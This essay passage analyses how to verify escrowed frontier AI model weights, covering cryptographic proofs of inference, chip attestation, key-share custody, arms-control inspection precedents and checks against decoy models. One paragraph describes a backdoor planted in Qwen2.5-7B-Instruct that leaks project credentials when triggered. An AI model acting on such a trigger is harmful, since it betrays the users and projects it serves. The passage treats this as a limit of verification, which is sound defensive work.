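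These proofs are feasible because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices $P$ and $Q$ by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. To check a claimed product $R$, the checker picks a random column of numbers $r$ and tests whether

$$P(Qr) = Rr,$$

which takes $3n^2$. For $n = 10{,}000$ that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. In arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most $1/p$, and the provers use number systems large enough to make such luck negligible.

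Proof systems for models use a related technique, the sumcheck protocol, which also works when the checker sees only commitments to the matrices. The proof works backwards from the score to the first layer, reducing a claim about each layer's output to one claim about that layer's input and another about its weights. The developer then proves the remaining claims about the weights against the commitment. The proof uses public lookup tables for steps that aren't multiplications or additions, such as exponentials.

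### What the proofs cost

Proof times have fallen quickly. The table compares four systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the speed of *zkLLM*, which dates from 2024. Solberg supplies the figures for *FlashProve*, Anthropic's competitor to *Sable*. The hardware and the lengths of text differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Proving time | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
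|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkLLM* | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | 17 to 20 MiB for models a tenth of that size | By design |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| *FlashProve* | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | Yes |

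In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) still put the limit for such systems at about 13 billion weights. By November, the largest handled about thirty times as many. *FlashProve* normally proves only the model's next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. At its reported speed, one chip would need a little over two and a half hours to prove the answers to a thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each.

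Liang and colleagues measured individual operations on made-up numbers and added up the times, so they haven't shown a complete proof for a real 13-billion-weight model. Each *Sable* proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is faster, taking milliseconds, but it gives up the usual cryptographic assumptions, and each proof includes some of the weights. A depositor guarding a frontier model would probably prefer the slower methods.

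The proofs also use whole numbers, while most models run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding can differ from one chip to another. Solberg therefore proves a whole-number version of each model. For the 32-billion-weight model in the table, this version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. A proof about the whole-number version would do little to verify an escrowed file that held the original. The parties could instead deposit the whole-number version and accept the small loss of quality.

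For a model with a trillion weights, much of the work would go into computing the commitment. Liang and colleagues report 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about 34 to 39 hours for the whole model on a single chip. The depositor would do this once and could reuse the commitment in every later proof.

None of the four systems proves the encryption, but Solberg also built a proof for BLAKE3 that allows a rough estimate of how long this would take. BLAKE3 is a hash function whose basic step can produce 64 bytes of random-looking output, and the proof takes 2.8 microseconds per step. If the parties used BLAKE3 instead of AES to generate the stream that hides the weights, a terabyte would need 15.6 billion steps, or about 12 hours. The actual time would be longer, since this figure leaves out other parts of the proof and the work of keeping it zero-knowledge. Nobody has standardised such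 a cipher for this purpose. Even so, proving the encryption of a frontier model looks like an engineering project of ordinary size, and proving time alone is no longer a good reason to dismiss it.

### Whose signature the beneficiary has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the depositor's machine with trust in the company that made its chips. A chip maker that certifies its chips' keys could also certify a key that isn't in any chip, and the resulting signatures would look genuine. Its government might order it to do so, and NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are all American. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of vendors own the chip designs, which makes the designs a poor basis for international verification. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

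The beneficiaries could ask for the encryption to be repeated on chips from a second maker. AES-GCM produces identical ciphertext from the same weights, key and initialization vectors, so the two digests must match. A false result would then require both makers' chips to be rigged in the same way. The repeat adds little assurance if both companies answer to the same government, and the parties may well disagree about who should supply the machines.

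The chip maker, or its government, could also block the opening of an escrow by revoking certificates, because NVIDIA's verifier does not release a key when it finds a revoked one. That rule makes sense for a company protecting its product, but in an escrow, attestation is safer as a record of the sealing than as a condition for decryption.

A stolen signing key would defeat attestation as well. In 2025 researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine undermine the protections behind its attestations. A valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the key, as Help Net Security points out. The depositor could have the machine in a government laboratory for months before the session, a much better opportunity than a thief would normally get.

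Mathematical proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker, but they depend on the design and the programs being correct. The flaw in Zcash's proofs went unnoticed for more than a year after its ceremony. *FlashProve* verifies its protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Solberg it only tests the programs that carry out the protocol. The beneficiaries would do well to commission a second checking program from people who have never seen the first.

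### What a valid proof leaves open

If the depositor proves all four equations, the beneficiaries know that the ciphertext contains weights that reach a certain score, but not that the developer itself relies on those weights. The developer might have trained a cheaper model that does well on this kind of question, or held back a better one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on this limit: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Liang and colleagues likewise warn against reading their certificates as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

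A model that has been deliberately sabotaged can also score well. The security firm ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a public model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the model ran as a coding assistant and encountered its trigger, it leaked a project's credentials. Ordinary test questions would be unlikely to include the trigger, so a valid proof of the model's score would probably not reveal the backdoor.

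A digital signature can confirm that a file matches its published version, but a frontier model in escrow may have no published version. Sharif's draft standard also covers signatures that tie a key to a particular running copy of a model, which could help link the deposit to the model in service.

Proofs about training would be stronger evidence because they could connect the final weights to a particular training run, but they are much further off. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They believe a different design could reduce the developer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%, with a first version in about three years. Nobody has built this system, and they list thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token,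 or the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

### Witnesses who guard the machine

Witnesses are poor at observing encryption but quite good at noticing physical tampering. This suggests that people should guard the machine while it produces the evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who design proof systems, also see a need for independent witnesses. They point out that without one, every commitment comes from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a training run that never happened. They want auditors to install their own device on the cables between computers. A network card with attested firmware would be easier to introduce, but they consider it weaker against well-resourced opponents and treat it as a stopgap.

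An individual author's draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, separates the roles similarly, in a system for issuing receipts at physical sites. The site's owner controls access to the attesting hardware and can unplug it but can't forge its signatures. The chip maker certifies the key inside the hardware, and a third party issues the statements. The draft forbids combining these roles in one organisation. In an escrow, the witnesses would take the site owner's role.

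The witnesses would record each chip's identity at the session and keep the machine off every network. The delegates would type in a nonce they had just generated. A stolen signing key in another building would be useless, because nothing outside the room could receive the nonce and sign a reply. To cheat, the depositor would have to extract the key before the session and get a modified machine past the inspection. Doing both is harder than doing either alone, but a state that supplies its own hardware could manage it.

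The four equations can also be handled at different times. The equations for the ciphertext and the key commitment involve the key $k$, which should exist in one piece only during the session. Until somebody can prove them for a file this large, the attested machine could certify them in front of the witnesses, along with the commitment $w$. The score doesn't involve the key, and the depositor keeps its own copy of the weights and the random string, so it can prove new scores from its own data centre whenever the beneficiaries send new questions.

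That would let the beneficiaries examine the sealed model every year without opening it, which no witness can offer. If the depositor stopped answering, the beneficiaries would find out while there might still be time to negotiate. The key shares would not be tested each year in this way, so their secrecy would still depend on seals and cameras.

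## The sceptical case that seals and custody fail against a state

After a sealing session, the secrecy of the key shares depends on seals, cameras and guards for as long as the deposit lasts. The most likely attackers are governments, which have laboratories, patience and legal power over every building on their territory. Sceptics doubt that a seal can withstand such an attacker.

Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, makes the sceptical case about seals and custody in AI data centres. The working paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, sketches how rival states could check what each other's AI chips are doing. As a worst case, it assumes that each government colludes with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world. The paper is not about escrow, so applying its argument here is an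 inference.

### A helpful layer

Cankaya calls tamper-evident seals and cameras "a helpful layer of defense", but thinks full assurance is unlikely in the near future, if ever, against a highly capable opponent whose abilities nobody fully knows. The design therefore never relies on a seal alone. It requires cameras, sensors or vetted guards from different backgrounds to continuously monitor the perimeter, the cables, who enters and which devices people touch. Inspectors check the seals only occasionally.

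Cankaya asserts these points on the basis of research experience and conversations with security experts, and asks readers for corrections. Roger Johnston's vulnerability assessment team, at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, reported that it could defeat every one of the more than 200 kinds of seal it had studied, most within minutes and with cheap tools.

A state can also buy the same seals, cameras and safe, build a copy of the vault, and practise attacks in secret until one works reliably. The random scratches or cut fibres in a good seal make it hard to forge, so practising on one seal doesn't produce a copy of another. But a burglar can still learn how to open that type of seal without leaving a mark.

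Cankaya's design also doesn't let confidential data leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form. An escrow sends nine encrypted copies of the weights abroad. Anyone that cautious would object to the escrow itself, however good the seals were.

### A cheat who has to stay hidden

Cankaya has a reply to the problem of replicas. A rehearsed attack still has to get past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt, and a state that has signed an agreement usually wants to hide its cheating. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such an opponent a covert adversary. If $G$ is what he gains by cheating, $C$ is what it costs him to be caught, and $p$ is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay when

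$$pC > G.$$

An open enemy can fail a hundred times and try again, but a covert cheat loses the first time somebody notices him.

Repeated checks favour the inspectors of a data centre, where a cheat has to keep cheating. By Cankaya's figures, if 1% of the reports are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. An escrow gives inspectors far fewer chances. A government that holds one share and wants to open the file early has to steal five more. If each theft has a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that all five go unnoticed is $0.9^5$, or 59%. If rehearsal has cut the risk to 1% per theft, that chance rises to 95%, and the penalty for being caught would have to be more than twenty times what the weights are worth to the government to deter it.

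These numbers are invented and depend on the nine countries not all using the same safe and seal. Detection is also less useful for an escrow than for a data centre, because a thief who has already decrypted the weights keeps them, whereas inspectors who catch forbidden work on monitored chips can demand that it stop.

### Thirty inspectors outside a missile factory

Hostile states have tried keeping inspectors continuously at each other's sites. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty let each side station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans chose a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviets chose a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

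The Americans began work at Votkinsk in July 1988. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how they patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and monitored every road vehicle and railcar that left. They worked in pairs around the clock. Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement, and each side kept an original of every report.

Life was dull for the American inspectors. Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse, recalled in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists that every inspector also sat 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, several times a week. Thirty people lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave. The Soviet inspectors had better conditions in Utah, where their government paid for a $1.6 million housing complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. DTRA,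 a US defence agency, gives 31 May 2001 as the end of monitoring at both plants, so the arrangement lasted almost 13 years and continued after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The inspectors at Votkinsk could do their job from outside the gate because a missile needs a railcar to leave the plant. A key share is small enough that someone could memorise it, or write it on a sleeve, and walk past inspectors at the exit. Inspectors guarding a key share would have to sit at the vault and see everyone who touches the safe.

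### Which vaults need guards

Once the ciphertext's digest is public, the file no longer needs guarding, because anyone can detect a change and eight other copies exist. Custody matters most in the day or two before that. During that time, nine delegations in one room can provide the continuous presence Cankaya wants, but they can't vouch for what happened to the machine before they arrived.

Afterwards, the keys and the devices that hold them need guarding. The depositor fears that someone will read six shares and open the file early. The beneficiaries also have to worry about the destruction of four shares, since the remaining five would be too few to open it. The depositor's own country holds one card, so it would have to destroy only three others.

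No seal can stop a government from reading the card in its own vault, since it owns the building and employs the guards. A single government gains little from doing so, because it still has only one share. The depositor's main worry is that six governments will read their cards and pool the shares in secret. Because the depositor keeps its own card, it needs reliable guards at only three of the eight foreign vaults to limit the plotters to five cards.

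Keeping two guards at a vault at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people once leave is included. Three vaults would need about thirty people, as many as each side could post under the 1987 treaty. That is affordable for a deposit of this importance. It would be harder to find three governments willing to let foreign guards stay beside their safes for ten years. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted foreign monitors because the arrangement was mutual, and here the depositor would have to accept guards beside its own card in return.

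An international body might be more welcome than the depositor's own officers. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed a database of 33 arms-control treaties and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. The paper also argues that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

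### One key share over ten years

Suppose the Canadians keep one card in Ottawa, in a sealed bag inside a safe that only two officers together can open, under a camera. An inspector checks the seal every three months, so she may learn of even a clumsy opening three months late. IAEA (2026) gives one month as its goal for detecting the loss of enough highly enriched uranium to make a bomb. A uranium thief would still need time to build the bomb, whereas someone who can read a card in seconds needs only enough time to reach five more vaults. A card that counts every use, much as an electronic seal logs every opening, would give the inspector better evidence than the bag does.

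After four years the vault needs rebuilding, and two officers fly the card to a temporary one in London, leaving the safe and the camera behind. For a day, the only evidence that nobody has tampered with the card is a numbered bag and the officers' word. If an airport guard insists on opening the bag, the broken seal will look the same as if a spy had opened it.

The staff also change. At Votkinsk, the two American team chiefs alternated every three to four weeks for the first 16 months, and the first Soviet team at Magna expected to stay two or three months. Over ten years, every custodian in Ottawa may leave. Each one will still know the card's PIN, so his successors must change the PIN and the safe's combination the day he leaves. These changes don't protect against a copy he may already have made. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about keeping good inspectors, who earn $80,000 to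 $130,000 a year at the existing international agencies, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Custodians don't need those engineers' skills, but a foreign intelligence service could offer them far more than their salaries for a few minutes with the card.

In the tenth year the card itself is wearing out. If the custodians copy the share onto a new card, some machine has to read it first, and that machine could keep it. A better method replaces the share with a different one, and cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1990s. Each holder $i$ picks a random curve $z_i$ of the same kind as Shamir's, except that its value at zero is zero. He privately sends every other holder $j$ the number $z_i(j)$. Each holder then adds the nine numbers, including his own, to his old share:

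$$f'(j) = f(j) + z_1(j) + z_2(j) + \dots + z_9(j)$$

Each added curve passes through the origin, so $f'(0) = f(0) = k$. The nine new shares give the same key as the old ones, and no machine had to assemble it. Old and new shares lie on different curves, so they can't be combined. A thief who steals five old shares and later five new ones still knows nothing about the key, provided he didn't also intercept the numbers the holders exchanged.

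Re-sharing is therefore worth doing long before the cards wear out. Suppose that each vault has a 2% chance a year that somebody secretly reads its card, independently of the others. If the shares never change, the chance that six or more leak within ten years is about 1 in 500. If the holders re-share every year, a thief has to get all six in the same year, and the chance over ten years falls to about 1 in 20 million. The second figure is too low to believe, because the vaults may not be independent: a state with one well-rehearsed trick could use it on six of them in the same week. Yearly re-sharing protects well against a thief who waits for mistakes at the nine vaults, but much less against a coordinated operation.

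The holders also have to destroy the old cards in front of witnesses. Six governments that each kept a secret copy of an old share could still open the file.

### What the inspectors lost in Iran

In June 2022 Iran broke the IAEA's chain of custody by removing all the cameras and monitoring equipment that inspectors had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. IAEA (2025) reports that the agency therefore lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), two of their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency says it will not be able to restore this knowledge.

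The IAEA still had inspectors at Iran's enrichment plants almost daily until Israel attacked the country's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks nine days later, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg.

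The latest report, dated 13 November 2026, is restricted, but journalists have seen it. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors still don't know the location of the 440.9 kg or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, writes that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material.

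Inspectors did regain access to undamaged sites for a time. In autumn 2025 Iran let them back into the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran research reactor and three other facilities in the capital, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to JNS's *IAEA*. At an undamaged facility, inspectors can count the fuel again and start a new record, but they can keep it up to date only while they have access. The inspections stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and by November the IAEA had returned only to Bushehr, in June and September.

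If Iran admitted inspectors to the bombed sites, they could weigh and sample whatever uranium it showed them. But if they found only 400 kg of the 440.9 kg of most enriched material, weighing it wouldn't show whether the rest was under rubble, scattered by the bombs or hidden by Iran. Centrifuges are harder to account for, because inspectors can count the ones they see, but no instrument reveals how many the workshops have made since the agency lost access to them in February 2021.

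Inspectors can recheck the ciphertext in an escrow, as they can reweigh uranium. But no later inspection can establish whether a key share has stayed secret, just as none can establish how many centrifuges were built.

The argument about covert adversaries also leaves out open refusal. Iran removed the cameras openly and refused access in official letters, so it didn't need to defeat a seal unnoticed. The consequences of open refusal may come late. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, 15 months after the inspectors left, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A government that hosts a key share could likewise order the foreign guards to leave. It could then do what it liked with one card, and the other holders would need a response that didn't depend on its cooperation.

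### Re-share, repeat or declare unverified

The possible responses depend on what the parties can still check. Nobody has agreed on rules like these for weights, so the table is inferred from the sealing procedure.

| What has happened | What the parties can still establish | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A ciphertext drive is damaged or missing | Which of the other copies match the published digest | Copy a good drive |
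| One to three cards are lost or spoiled | Whether six of the rest still give the key behind the commitment $c$ | Re-share among all nine countries |
| Somebody may have read up to five shares | Nothing about who read them | Re-share and destroy the old cards |
| Somebody may have read six shares from the same period | Nothing about whether he has used them | None that works, so the depositor should assume the weights have leaked |
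| Four or more cards are lost or spoiled | That nobody can rebuild the key | Repeat the sealing session |
| Evidence appears that someone rigged the original session | Possibly the condition of the machine, if it is still under seal | Repeat the session or declare the deposit unverified |

Re-sharing is the easiest repair, and it doesn't need the depositor. Six honest holders can do it, and in the process they can replace a burnt card and exclude a country that has expelled its guards. The excluded country's old share is then useless unless five other holders have kept their old shares.

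The parties can fix a bad file or a lost key only by repeating the session, and the depositor must come back with the weights. Repeating it can't undo a leak, because anyone who has the old ciphertext and six old shares can still open the old file. A repeat therefore restores the beneficiaries' confidence but does little for the depositor, who may see no reason to agree to one, particularly after a quarrel.

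That leaves the third option, which the IAEA has had to use in Iran. A European Union statement published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, notes that the agency cannot draw any safeguards conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. Without accusing anyone of theft, the agency has withdrawn the assurance that other countries had relied on. Beneficiaries could likewise record that they no longer have grounds for confidence in a deposit. They should keep the file, since it may still be good, but not count on it when planning for a cut-off.

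The parties need to agree in advance on a consequence of the declaration, such as requiring the depositor to hold a new session within 90 days. The declaration also shouldn't depend on a government making an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power backs the suspect, and they want automatic triggers in any AI treaty. For a deposit, two missed inspections in a row could be the trigger, so that a small beneficiary would not have to accuse the United States.

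### Accident or cheating

Cankaya points out that inspectors can't tell from a mismatched digest alone whether the cause is cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a memory chip, or a fault in the checking software. If cheats know that inspectors will blame anomalies on malfunction, the threat of detection no longer deters them. But if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement soon collapses. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system until they know its usual false alarms, and to agree on steps for disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice, though the paper doesn't specify those steps.

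A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the version of the proposal posted for discussion, thinks false alarms are its weakest part. The commenter argues that deterrence works only if alarms reliably indicate cheating. If false alarms are frequent, a cheater doesn't need to avoid setting off alarms, because inspectors can mistake the real ones for false ones and will get used to ignoring anomalies. The commenter doesn't see what anyone could build to fix this.

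A dispute of this kind arose at Votkinsk in March 1990. The Americans had installed CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured a missile's second stage to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The Soviets did not accept that it was ready for use. When a railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March, both sides agreed to park it inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly. On 9 March the Soviets took it away without a scan, and two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

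This could have been an attempt to smuggle out banned missiles. The American commander asked to look inside the first canister, and the Soviets opened it. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described this as probably the highest-level complaint so far under the treaty. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure. The scanner was working by the end of the month. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes the missile as an intercontinental one, which the treaty did not ban, and attributes the incident to a disagreement about whether the scanner was ready.

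Inspectors living on site could watch the railcar for eight days and then look inside the canister. A dispute over a key share can't be settled this way, because the seal is there to detect anyone looking inside. If the bag in Ottawa is found torn, the Canadians can produce the camera recordings and the visitors' log, but these may never establish what happened.

The parties can avoid much of the problem by choosing responses that don't depend on the cause. Under Cankaya's strict rule for data centres, an operator that can't produce a record matching its digest fails the check. The operator there holds the only copy of the record, whereas in an escrow the owner of a bad drive can copy another one without an inquiry. After a torn bag, a dead camera or an opened safe, the holders re-share, whether the cause was espionage or an accident. A country then has nothing to fear from reporting its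 own accident.

A dishonest government could exploit this tolerance by causing repeated accidents, since every re-sharing means more travel and more handling of cards. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on faults because a device can leak one bit of information each time it fails on purpose, and such a limit would also work here. Each country might be allowed two unexplained faults in five years, and after a third it would lose its card until an investigation found the cause.

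## Whether the weights that entered the room were the real model

Even a perfect sealing session preserves whatever file the depositor brings. If that file is last year's model, the digests will match, the trial decryption will succeed, and nine countries will guard the wrong file for ten years. More witnesses or a proof about the file would not help, because the substitution would have happened before the session began.

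The depositor has an obvious motive to substitute a weaker model, since it could get credit for sharing its best model and still keep its lead. Test prompts would expose a crude decoy, but the depositor could bring a slightly smaller model from the same family, or the real model after extra training that made it worse in a single field such as cybersecurity.

### The reference warhead

A treaty that made countries dismantle nuclear warheads would tempt them to hand over fakes. Inspectors can't look inside a warhead to check, because its design is secret. The treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided this problem by dealing with missiles and bombers instead, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

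One way to verify a nuclear warhead is to measure a few characteristics, such as the mass of plutonium, and tell the inspector only whether each is acceptable. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, object that the list of characteristics may be incomplete, so a fake could pass every test. Checking a model by its score on a set of questions has the same weakness, because a good decoy could also pass.

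More recent work compares each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do this without measuring anything secret in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An earlier paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, explains the steps. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into detectors, where the neutrons leave bubbles that people can count. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with $N_{\text{pre}}$ bubbles, chosen so that

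$$N_{\text{pre}} + N_{\text{exp}} = N_{\text{max}},$$

where $N_{\text{exp}}$ is the number that a genuine warhead should add and $N_{\text{max}}$ is a total both sides have agreed. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector counts $N_{\text{max}}$ bubbles, apart from random noise, and learns nothing about the design. The host offers the detectors in pairs. The inspector decides which of each pair to use on the reference and which on the warhead under test, so the host can't prepare one to suit a fake. In a simulation with an $N_{\text{max}}$ of 1,000, the host replaced the tungsten in a test object with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, a simple statistical test missed the swap less than 1% of the time.

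The zero-knowledge protocol shows only that two objects are the same. In September 2014 a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, spent a day on the proposal. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) points out that the objects the host presents could all match one another and still be equivalent to empty containers. Somebody has to establish by other means that the reference object is a warhead. The panel's conference paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, adds that the reference must be present at every later comparison, so inspectors need continuity of knowledge about it throughout the inspections.

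### A warhead from a random missile

The usual answer is to take the reference warhead from a weapon in service. Glaser and his co-authors would choose one or more at random at deployment sites, seal them in containers and bring them to the dismantlement facility under a strict chain of custody. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) explain that inspectors who arrive unannounced at a missile site and pick a warhead from one of the missiles can expect it to be real, because a country's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. For more confidence, inspectors can take several warheads from different missiles and compare them.

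The argument is plausible, but the published experiments don't test it. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes acquiring the reference through its "situational context" as common to the studies in this field. Vavrek and colleagues admit in a footnote that every measurement's value depends on the reference being authentic. They leave open how to establish that, since a full answer needs classified knowledge of how a country looks after its stockpile. The latest version, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), still uses a randomly chosen deployed weapon as its example. The experiment used plates of highly enriched uranium as the reference and depleted uranium as the fake, so it tested the comparison but assumed the reference was authentic.

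### Drawing lots among the developer's machines

A developer also needs to keep its real model in service, because customers pay for it and compare it with its rivals. The beneficiaries could therefore check the deposit against machines that are answering customers. Applying random selection to escrow is an inference from the warhead papers, though other work on AI contains parts of the idea. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) suggests a way to confirm that a developer deploys the same model that an outside body has checked. The company that hosts the developer's service would be given the model's hash and would refuse to run weights whose hash differed.

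For an escrow, the developer would commit to the digest $d$ of the weights it intends to deposit. It would then list the machines that serve this model, counting each group of chips that together hold a copy as one machine. The beneficiaries would pick $n$ machines at random and check whether the weights on each one have digest $d$.

The developer has to commit to a model before the beneficiaries draw machines. Otherwise it could run a decoy on some of its machines, see which ones the beneficiaries picked, and declare whichever model all of those were running. It would be caught only if the draw included both machines running the decoy and machines running the real model.

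Suppose the developer has committed to a decoy and runs it on a fraction $f$ of its machines. The cheat succeeds only if all $n$ picks land on decoys:

$$P = f^n$$

Three picks miss the cheat 12.5% of the time when the decoy is on half the machines, and 73% of the time when it is on 90% of them.

| Share of machines running the decoy | Chance that three picks miss the cheat | Picks needed to cut that chance below 5% |
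|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 90% | 73% | 29 |
| 99% | 97% | 299 |

(The formula assumes a large number of machines. If there are only ten and five run the decoy, three picks miss it 8.3% of the time.)

The lower rows look discouraging, but $f$ is also roughly the share of customers who get the worse model. For an even chance of surviving ten picks, the developer would need to run the decoy on 93% of its machines. Few companies would do that to their customers for long, but one might well do it for a night, and a government that wanted the substitution could compensate it for the lost business.

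If the picks match, the weights don't have to travel under guard from the data centre to the sealing room. The depositor can bring a drive from anywhere, because the witnesses can check it against $d$ when it arrives. This is an advantage over a reference warhead, which is useful only while somebody can vouch for where it has been.

The check on the machines is hard because a machine in service rarely holds the weights in the form the developer stores. Software cuts them into slices for different chips and may also rearrange or compress them. The developer would therefore also have to commit to the conversion program and the digests of the slices. The witnesses could then run the same program on the deposited file and check whether it produces the same slices. Neither the draw nor the comparison would reveal any hidden defects in genuine weights.

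### Eight minutes to swap a model

The formula is valid only if the draw is random, the list includes every machine that serves the model, and those machines are serving real customers. Most importantly, nobody may change a machine between the draw and the check.

That last assumption is much safer for missiles. Swapping a warhead takes a trained crew and lifting equipment, but a machine that reads 2 GB a second can load a terabyte of new weights in just over eight minutes. A machine with enough spare memory could hold both models and switch between them almost immediately. If the developer can load the decoy onto each chosen machine before an inspector reaches it, the developer doesn't need to run the decoy for customers. Drawing more machines then doesn't help, because the cheat works on every one.

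Inspectors would therefore have to be in the data hall when the numbers are drawn and immediately disconnect the chosen machines from the network. The operator will probably ask for a few minutes to let the machines finish their customers' requests. This is normal good practice, but it also gives a dishonest operator enough time to cheat, so the parties should agree beforehand that some customers will get error messages.

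Unplugging a machine doesn't help if the decoy is already on its local drive. Inspectors need to know which weights the chips were using, which may differ from those on the drive, and they can only find out by running a program on the developer's machine. Attestation could help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests authenticating a tested model by showing that the same code and weights run in a trusted execution environment during the test and in deployment. If every machine in service could sign the digest of the weights it was using, the beneficiaries could check them all at the same moment instead of sampling. They would then depend on the chip maker's signature, as with any attestation.

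The list of machines is another weak point. A determined government could build a data hall for the inspection and have its own staff pose as customers. To detect this, the beneficiaries could have people at home send the service unusual requests, which inspectors would then look for on the chosen machines. But the inspectors may also see other people's conversations, which the developer will have promised to keep private. The sceptics have a strong case here, because the developer controls the building, the network and the list. Random selection would make a substitution expensive for a company that serves millions of people, but it gives much less protection against a state willing to stage a whole data centre.

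### Asking the public service the same questions

The beneficiaries can also test the deposit without entering a data centre. The delegates compare the deposited model's answers to their sealed prompts with the public service's answers.

The delegates should collect the public service's answers before the session. If they put the prompts to the service afterward, the developer already knows them and can send them to the decoy. Over several months, people in the nine countries could ask the questions through ordinary paid accounts and seal the replies, and the delegates would reveal the prompts only in the room. The developer would have received these requests among millions of others, without knowing which ones would matter. Answers from months earlier would also expose a developer that put a decoy into service just for the night of the inspection.

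Probabilities are more informative than text. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and then the software picks a token. Chan and colleagues propose comparing the logarithms of these probabilities on a secret set of prompts, especially prompts unlike the training data. They cite some evidence that different models give different probabilities on such prompts. They acknowledge that if only the developer has the final weights, an outside body can do little to verify the deployed model. A sealing session partly solves this problem, because the weights are in the room and the delegates can run them on any prompt they choose.

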